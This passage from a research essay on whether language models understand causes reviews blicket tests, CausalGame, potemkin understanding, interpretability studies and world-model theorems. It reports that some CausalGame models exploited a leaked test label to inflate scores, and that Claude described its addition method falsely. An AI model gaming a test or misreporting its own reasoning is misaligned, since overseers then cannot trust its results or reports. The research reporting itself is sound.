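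Suppose A and B are the blickets. Under the OR rule, a player can try each object alone. Only A and B light the machine, so only one hypothesis fits. Under the AND rule, those four tests would all leave the machine dark. The player should instead put all the objects on, then remove each in turn, putting it back before removing the next. The light goes out only when A or B is missing, so again only one hypothesis fits. Neither rule is harder for a player who knows which tests to run.

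Early models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM failed tasks that required inferring causal structure from observations, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026). *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reported that Google's LaMDA was largely unable to track the evidence. The paper suggested that this kind of learning might require exploring the real world and might not be possible from language alone.

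*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the experiment into a text game. Models such as GPT-4o were noticeably worse at AND rules than at OR rules, and they wasted many of their tests. Even when given the results of ideal tests, every model except DeepSeek's reasoning model fell clearly short of perfect accuracy on AND rules. Human adults also lean towards OR, while four-year-olds readily accept an AND rule when the evidence supports it. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models learned this bias from text written by adults. If so, models learn people's mistakes about causes from text along with their knowledge. Asking the models to list hypotheses and eliminate them substantially reduced the bias.

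In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared six models with adults who could choose their own tests. The researchers called the objects "nexioms" to make the task less recognisable. A player succeeded by naming both the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
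| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models trail the "top" humans on AND rules, but they define top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten that group on accuracy. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, did better than the average adult on both rules. When it succeeded with an AND rule, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for successful adults and 8.5 for the top group. But GPT-5 played only six arrangements of the objects, four times each, so its 24 rounds are weaker evidence than 24 different puzzles would be.

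GPT-5's training text probably included descriptions of blicket experiments, and it may have learned a good strategy from them. But that text could not have shown which objects would start this machine. GPT-5 had to choose tests and draw conclusions from the results, so the sceptical claim that models cannot apply what they learn from text to new cases is wrong, at least in this small, noise-free world. People don't find it easy to learn from someone else's experiments either. Under the AND rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests.

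Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that LLMs generate plausible explanations from patterns in human text but don't check them against reality unless people connect them to other systems. The blicket game provides such a connection. Floridi and colleagues think that needing this connection proves their point. It shows that a model can't verify an explanation alone, but a scientist can't do so without instruments either, and in the blicket game the model decided what to check.

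### When the evidence misleads

Real investigations are messier than blicket games because important causes may be hidden and the available data may be a biased sample. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds these problems into 14 scenarios in which a model designs drones. The model divides protection among seven parts, such as the engine and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on those that come back. It then submits a report explaining its final design, which flies as a fleet of 1,000.

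In one scenario, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy. Suppose bad weather breaks half of all antennas, and 80% of drones with broken antennas return, compared with 40% of those with working ones. Two-thirds of the returning drones then have broken antennas, so the antenna looks like the part to strengthen. But strengthening it until it never broke would reduce the share of drones that return from 60% to 40%.

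The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones home, while the best possible designs would have brought back 78–85%. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in their reports, and even models with winning designs rarely explained them correctly. Giving models more computing power for reasoning did not consistently help. Some models with access to tools identified the scenario from a label that the test software leaked, which raised their drones' survival rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points on those trials. The researchers then fixed the leak.

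The poor reports are stronger evidence for the sceptics than the failure to match the best designs, which come from someone who already knows the hidden equations. By Woodward's standard, a designer who found a good drone by trial and error, but couldn't say what would happen if its antenna were stronger, would not understand why the design works. However, Claude Opus 4.5 is older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and blicket scores rose steeply from one generation of models to the next, so newer models may do better.

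### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an LLM can define a concept correctly without understanding it, although a student who can define a concept has usually understood it. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. They call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

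Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as a slant rhyme, a dominant strategy or the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples of that concept. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, which the researchers report as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

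The models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o's two responses conflicted in about a third of cases, while those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, conflicted in fewer than 2%. In a separate test, models wrote new questions, answered them and marked their own answers. One model correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not mark its answer correct. On average, 31% of the marks were wrong, and o3-mini did no better than average.

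*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human comparison group. It also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The paper doubled only the recognition scores in its main table, but the post halves all three columns. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to part of this by pointing to mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also found that requiring several correct uses as well as a definition improved later performance only modestly. Without a human comparison group, though, nobody can say how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as 20–30% of the time.

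The newest models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from January 2025, so its failure rates may no longer hold. The concepts it tested also had little to do with physical causes, but the same gap could easily arise in reasoning about those. A model could explain why survivors are a biased sample and then strengthen the antenna anyway. On Hills's account, this would be a failure to understand why, because understanding why requires people to apply an explanation to similar cases as well as give it. A test for potemkins in causal reasoning would ask both models and people to define confounding, solve the glim problem and design the drone.

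## What has been found inside trained models

Researchers can look for shortcuts by asking a model better questions or by examining how it computes its answers. They can record every number in an LLM's calculation, change some of them and rerun the rest, which nobody can do with a human brain. The numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and none is labeled.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz sort the findings into three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding if one internal representation responds to the same thing however a text describes it. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it represents the current state of the world and, in the best case, updates that representation as the world changes. It has *principled* understanding if it has replaced many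 separate facts with a rule that generates them. Understanding why things happen mostly requires principled understanding, because someone can know which bridges fell without knowing why they fell.

### Reading a network and editing it

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. To test whether a layer's activations show that a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can run many texts through the network and record the activations. They then train a much simpler program, called a probe, to identify the texts about the bridge from the activations alone. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

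A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Beckmann and Queloz describe a climate simulation with no variable for jet streams. A classifier could still find jet streams in its numbers, but nobody would say the simulation understands them. Researchers therefore also edit the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, on the network instead of the world.

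In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature, or pattern of activity, in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz count this as conceptual understanding. The result is good evidence that a single representation connects many descriptions and affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show whether the model could explain why a bridge sways in the wind.

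### An Othello board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who has only a list of the moves must therefore work out each disc's current colour from the whole game.

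Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as C5 or D6, and included no board or rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

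They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The complex probes' error rate rose to about 26% on an untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probes alone.

The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe's output differed for one square, and compared the moves the network predicted as most likely with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves among those predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

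| Type of position (1,000 of each) | Errors if the edit had no effect | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is stronger evidence, because no training game could have contained those positions. In effect, the researchers asked which moves would be legal if one disc were a different colour, and the network gave nearly the right answer. This what-if question is about what makes a move legal, so by Woodward's standard the network has some understanding of why moves are legal.

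*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that linear probes do work if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This makes sense because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players when stated from the point of view of the player about to move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

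A model can represent the board without having learned the general rule of the game. Lin and colleagues (2024), as described by Beckmann and Queloz, found that Othello-GPT uses many local rules. One updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track the stage of the game and favour edge squares late on. Nanda and colleagues also found hints that the model uses several methods to predict legal moves near the end, when few squares are left. A person who has learned the trapping rule could switch to a ten-by-ten board at once, but a rule about A4 and its neighbours would help little there.

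### Good directions from an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

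Two stricter tests check whether a network has a coherent map of a city. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same final destination, the network should allow the same onward directions after both. If the routes reach different corners, it should allow different onward directions.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks they had trained on routes through Manhattan, based on real taxi pickups and drop-offs. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data contained only a start, a destination and a list of compass directions for each route. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. The first found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

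| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection correctly | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips with a random detour at 1% of turns | 69% | At least 99% |
| Valid trips with a random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | At least 99% |
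| Valid trips with a random detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the second network's directions. It contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether random errors could explain these flaws, they added such errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network made mistakes. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

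Reading a network's internal state is not enough to judge what it can do, since a probe could find the taxi's position 91% of the time in a network that could hardly ever recover from a few wrong turns. The comparison between the networks also supports Pietsch's view that variety in the training data matters more than repetition. Random walks constantly show what to do after a wrong turn, which shortest routes never do. Similarly, when Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves in Othello, the network trained on random games went on playing almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

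### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also discovers Newtonian mechanics. They simulated solar systems with orbits like those of known planets around other stars, and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems outside its training data.

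They then trained the network a little further, on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at points along its path. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had already represented something like this law should have needed only a few examples. Instead, it predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

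The more general method is to train a network on many small, invented datasets and see how it extrapolates to other cases. If it has learned that some feature of the world matters, it should treat cases that share that feature alike. Networks trained on Othello extrapolated as if the legal next moves mattered rather than the board itself, although two quite different boards can have the same legal moves. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because a network can compute the board to work out the legal moves and still rely on the list of moves when it learns something new.

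The orbit experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that predicting well enough forces a model to find the underlying reality. But the network had little reason to find gravity, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every path was an ellipse around the sun, and Kepler's laws were enough to predict it. A harder test would include planets that disturb one another's orbits, or moons and falling apples, whose paths ellipses alone would predict badly. A defender of the network could also argue that a few examples of forces were not enough to bring out what it had learned. Vafa and colleagues have a good practical answer, that the point of knowing Newton's law is to use it on new problems. They also found that networks that did better on their probe were better at learning new tasks based on the same world.

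### From memorised sums to a rule

The best-understood case of a network finding a principle comes from arithmetic on a circle. On a clock, 9 + 5 makes 2, because the count starts again after 12. In a study that Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on such sums with a circle of 113 numbers, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones, as a student who had memorised the answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

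The researchers worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number into an angle, so that going once round the circle corresponded to 113, and combined the angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y.

It then gave each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of

cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113),

where k is how many times faster than once round the circle the angle turns. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores exactly 1 whatever the value of k. With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. A faster circle separates neighbours better but brings in rivals elsewhere. With k = 2, for example, the answer 70 also scores 0.998. The network added the scores from five different speeds, and only the right answer did well on all of them.

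Switching off parts of the network at different points in training showed that the rule formed gradually, while the network still relied heavily on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums then jumped as the network lost those answers, because the training procedure penalised large weights and so favoured a compact solution. Accuracy did not jump when the network was trained without that penalty.

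Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets the main philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding. It fits Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression, since a short procedure replaced a long table. Like the one-line formula for falling objects, it captures a real principle but can do only one thing with it. It falls well short of Hills's list, because the network cannot follow someone else's explanation of the sum, give its own, or apply the method to a circle of 97 numbers.

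### How far small networks resemble large ones

All of these networks were trained from scratch on a single kind of record. The orbit network's training data never included the word "gravity", while an LLM's includes many explanations of Newton's law, so the orbit network's failure is weak evidence about LLMs. The successes are limited too, because an Othello board has only 64 squares and its full state is visible, unlike that of a hospital or a power station. The small networks are better evidence about what can happen. Next-token prediction can produce an internal model that supports correct answers to what-if questions, but a network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the principle behind the data.

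Vafa and colleagues also tried their tests on LLMs, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so any statement that could truthfully follow one could follow the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a model might answer inconsistently because of how the questions are worded. Still, the gap between solving the puzzles and treating equivalent clues alike looks much like the one in the taxi networks.

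### Tracing answers inside Claude

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They replaced part of the model with a substitute made of features people could interpret, drew a diagram of which features influenced which, and checked the diagram by editing the original model.

Researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced how it produced its answer, "Austin". Features for Texas, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer, became active and combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The trace also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which the model could have learned from seeing the names together. The model was using a chain of two facts and a simple association at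 the same time.

The model also added 36 and 59 in an unusual way. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one pathway estimated the total at around 92, while others computed its ending, including the last digit, 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was the school method of carrying the 1.

This explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer. This is probably because the model learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. A person who explains carrying, by contrast, has usually done sums that way at some point. The mismatch is good evidence that a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, though not that the model fails to understand addition. This matters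 for Altman's test of asking a future GPT-8 how it discovered quantum gravity.

Lindsey and colleagues said that their traces gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes. A trace of one answer also doesn't show how the model handles the same question when it is worded differently.

### Ideas on the way to an answer

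A year later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied newer Claude models with a method that applies to any prompt. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They could then list, at any point, the words a model was disposed to use, including words that never appeared in its output.

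Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the list at the middle layers included "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the intermediate idea with a random one from the same category produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Editing the intermediate idea worked at earlier layers than editing the answer directly, as expected if the model used the idea to find the answer. This counts against the possibility that the edit worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contained a trace of "8". When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the method also picked up the results in the right order, first 21, then 42 and finally 49.

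These patterns accounted for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they mattered most for reasoning in several steps. The researchers found this by giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
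| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position across many layers, the model could still judge whether a review was favourable or pick answers out of a text, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. This suggests that written steps can replace some of the model's internal computation and are not just explanations added afterwards.

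The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes run outside awareness and share a small "workspace" whose contents we can report. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it invited outside comment. One of the commentaries, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory and whose questions led to some of the later experiments. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer from the AI company Hugging Face, likewise says that the work does not show whether Claude has them.

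The experiments show that the same idea can feed into several different answers, which is part of what Hills and Woodward ask for. This is more useful evidence about understanding why than a stored fact would be. But answering a question about spiders' legs requires connecting only two facts. Making the same kind of edit in the road-salt example would test causal understanding more directly.

### Many methods at once

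Beckmann and Queloz think that LLMs reach all three levels of understanding in some cases, but they also give the best argument against being reassured by this. They describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Training puts little limit on how many methods a model can store, so a sound principle, a rough rule of thumb and a memorised answer may all be active on the same question, and the output depends on their combined effect. If they are right, finding a circuit that implements a sound principle doesn't show that the circuit will determine the model's answer.

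Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are believable. The models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a valid argument about apples and fruit. People also make this mistake and rely on rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a conflict, override the rule of thumb and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. This describes good scientists well, but it may overstate how often people in general do it.

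Other evidence suggests that the mechanisms for reasoning and recitation are at least partly separate. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. If all of its reasoning had been recitation, that ability should have declined along with its memory.

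Beckmann and Queloz say that an LLM's mechanisms seem to lack central control. The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues can be used to argue for or against this view. A shared set of ideas that many processes can use makes the model look less like a collection of isolated mechanisms. But the model used the same information in two separate ways, and an edit to one left the other unchanged, so it named the language as French while continuing to write good Spanish.

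Another of their experiments comes close to measuring how unified a model's ideas are. They replaced the pattern for one thing with the pattern for another, such as France with China, and asked several questions that depended on it, such as the capital, main language and continent. If the model used one representation to answer all of these questions, nearly all the answers should have changed to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 did, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. The edit worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The method may have caused some of the failures, since it can find only ideas that correspond to a single token and it did worst where the original idea had barely registered. The rest would be cases where the model reached its answer in some other way.

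## Whether general competence requires a model of causes

The network that predicted orbits without finding gravity shows that a system can do one task well without a model of causes. General intelligence means doing many tasks well in changing conditions, and some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that this requires such a model. A proof would support the first premise of the sceptical argument, that general intelligence requires understanding why things happen.

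Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is much weaker than its common interpretation, which is that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Under the theorem, a controller that always did the same thing could count as a "model". Richens and Everitt's own theorem links what an agent must know to how well it copes when somebody changes its environment.

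### Reading a cause off a bet

Suppose an agent bets each day on whether a machine will break down (Y = 1) or keep running (Y = 0), and wins a point if it is right. We tell it that a saboteur will break the machine with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. We do not know q, the chance that the machine breaks without sabotage, but we can work it out from the agent's bets. The total chance of a breakdown is

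p + (1 − p) × q.

A good agent bets that the machine will keep running until the probability that it stops, p + (1 − p) × q, passes one half, and then switches its bet. If the agent switches at p = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625 × q = 0.5, so q = 0.2.

Now we force the machine to run hot (X = 1) and offer the same bets. The agent switches at p = 1/6, so 1/6 + 5/6 × q = 1/2, and q = 0.4. Forcing the machine to run hot has doubled the chance of a breakdown, so we have learned from the agent's bets alone that heat affects breakdowns. If heat were only a sign of coming failure, the agent would still have switched at p = 0.375.

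Richens and Everitt prove that a longer series of such questions can recover the causal model of everything that influences the agent's payoff. The model includes causal links between variables the agent cannot see, as well as probabilities for each link. The agent's bets do not reveal what breakdowns cause, because those effects do not change what the agent wins.

An agent without the causal model would do badly on some of these bets. In the barometer example, if it treated a needle somebody had pushed down as if it had fallen by itself, it would bet on a storm. Storms come on only 10% of days, so it would be right 10% of the time, when betting against a storm would have been right 90% of the time. An agent's regret is the difference between the most it could have scored and what it did score, which here is 0.8 points a day.

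### How good the agent has to be

The theorem covers agents that keep their regret low under every mixture of a large class of interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. These interventions include fixing a variable, shifting it by a set amount and reversing it. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so making good decisions requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

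The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment, which is true of betting on the weather but not of steering a ship. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption. The proof further requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent with one choice that is always best needs to know nothing about the environment. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the theorem has exceptions with measure zero. For example, a variable might change how widely the payoff varies but not its average, so an agent that cared only about the average could ignore it.

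Real agents make mistakes, and a second theorem allows for them. Suppose our betting agent has a regret of at most 0.04. When q = 0.2, its two bets differ in value by at most 0.04 if p is between 0.35 and 0.4, so it could switch anywhere in that range. We would then estimate q to be between 0.17 and 0.23. That is precise enough to detect that running hot raises the chance to 0.4, but we would miss a cause that raised it to 0.21. In general, for small regrets, the largest possible error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent can use an accurate causal model to find good decisions under all these changes.

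A sceptic might object that the theorem assumes its conclusion, since an agent that knows the best bet after every intervention already knows a lot about what interventions do. Richens and other colleagues later conceded something close to this in a footnote about interpretability research, where they wrote that assuming good behaviour under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". The theorem is still informative, because it is not obvious that bets on a single outcome would reveal the causes of that outcome's causes. But it does not show that an agent with more modest abilities must have a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, though less of it.

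### Goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the agent to achieve many different goals in a single environment that its actions affect. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the whole state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer.

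The proof again relies on a choice between two options. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, after which the door swings shut. We give the robot this goal:

*Either press the left button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then open it more than k times.*

The robot's first press commits it to one option, so it should choose the more likely one. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so when k = 2 it should press the right button. The chance of at most three is 65%, so when k = 3 it should press the left. We can infer from this switch from right to left at k = 3 that the door opens about three times in ten. If the door opened 60% of the time, the switch would come at k = 6.

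Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that we can recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this gives √(0.5/50) = 0.1.

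| Transition probability P | Subgoals n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The agent in the fourth row succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, but it must still know the transition probabilities quite accurately because its goals are so long. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable and know almost nothing about rare events.

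Agents with only immediate goals, by contrast, need to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely each one is to work. Suppose a robot has to open a door on its next move by pushing a green button or a red one. It should push green if green works 90% of the time and red 60%, but also if green works 20% of the time and red 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent performs perfectly on all such one-step goals, its choices can't usefully narrow down the transition probabilities. The result doesn't show that next-token predictors can do without a model of the text, because their loss depends on the probabilities they assign, not only on which token they rank first.

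Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They still were, on average, when the agents did well at most long goals.

### Agents that toss coins or cannot see everything

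The 2025 theorem did not cover agents that choose at random or agents that see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment, though its choices reveal the probabilities less precisely. The proof for such agents also requires a failure rate below one half.

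Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average across a set of tests. Suppose one outcome has a chance of 80% and the other 20%. An agent that always bets on the likelier outcome wins 80% of the time. One that bets wrongly in a share w of cases wins 80% − 60% × w, a relative loss of 0.75 × w, so a loss of 3% means it bet wrongly in only 4% of cases. Nayebi also shows that good performance requires memory when the agent can't see everything. For example, if two corridors look the same but only one leads to a trap, the agent has to remember which one it entered to predict well.

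He also warns that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must notice differences that never affect whether it achieves its goals. What a system must know therefore depends on which tasks we include in general competence.

### What it means to encode a model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that some people would count any policy for choosing actions as containing one implicitly. In these theorems, an agent encodes a model if somebody who knew all its choices could calculate the model from them. The betting agent might follow just two rules:

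*Bet on a breakdown if p is above 0.375. If the machine has been forced to run hot, do so if p is above 1/6.*

Neither rule contains the number 0.2 or the fact that heat causes breakdowns. We worked both out with algebra, and we needed to know the agent's payoffs to do so. The agent may be unable to do the same calculation or to use its result for anything except betting. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show an agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

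By Woodward's standard, the betting agent still has some understanding of breakdowns, because it correctly answers what-if questions about heat and sabotage through its bets. It has little of what Hills requires, since it cannot explain why the machine failed, follow an engineer's explanation or apply the idea to a different machine. Strevens would ask whether the agent grasps a correct explanation, and nothing in its behaviour shows that it does.

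These agents also don't need to encode some kinds of causal knowledge. Suppose pressing a switch starts a pump and turns on a warning light at the same time. A robot that only has to press the switch needs to know that both come on, but not whether the pump powers the light or the light's circuit powers the pump. The difference matters if somebody removes the bulb, because that could stop a pump powered by the light's circuit. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

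Nayebi shows that counterfactuals generally can't be inferred from an agent's choices either. In the earlier example, a treatment either has no effect or saves half of the patients and kills the other half, and the survival rate is the same in both cases. If nobody can tell the two types of patient apart, an agent that chooses treatments will do equally well in either case. Its choices therefore can't show whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

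### What the theorems do for each premise

The theorems support a weak version of the first premise. A system that copes with a very wide range of changes, or achieves a very wide range of long-term goals, must have learned a lot about the effects of its actions and other interventions. If general intelligence includes that kind of competence, it requires a large part of the ability to answer what-if questions. But no person copes with every possible intervention, so human-level intelligence requires only a partial causal model, perhaps a patchy one. The theorems do not show that it requires explanations.

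The proofs themselves don't support the second premise, that training on prediction cannot produce understanding why, because they don't depend on how the agent learned or what it is made of. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Combined with the causal hierarchy theorem, this means that a learner with only passive records and no causal assumptions will generally *act* badly after some interventions, as well as answer questions about them badly. But this repeats Pearl's argument and has the same gap when the records are human text.

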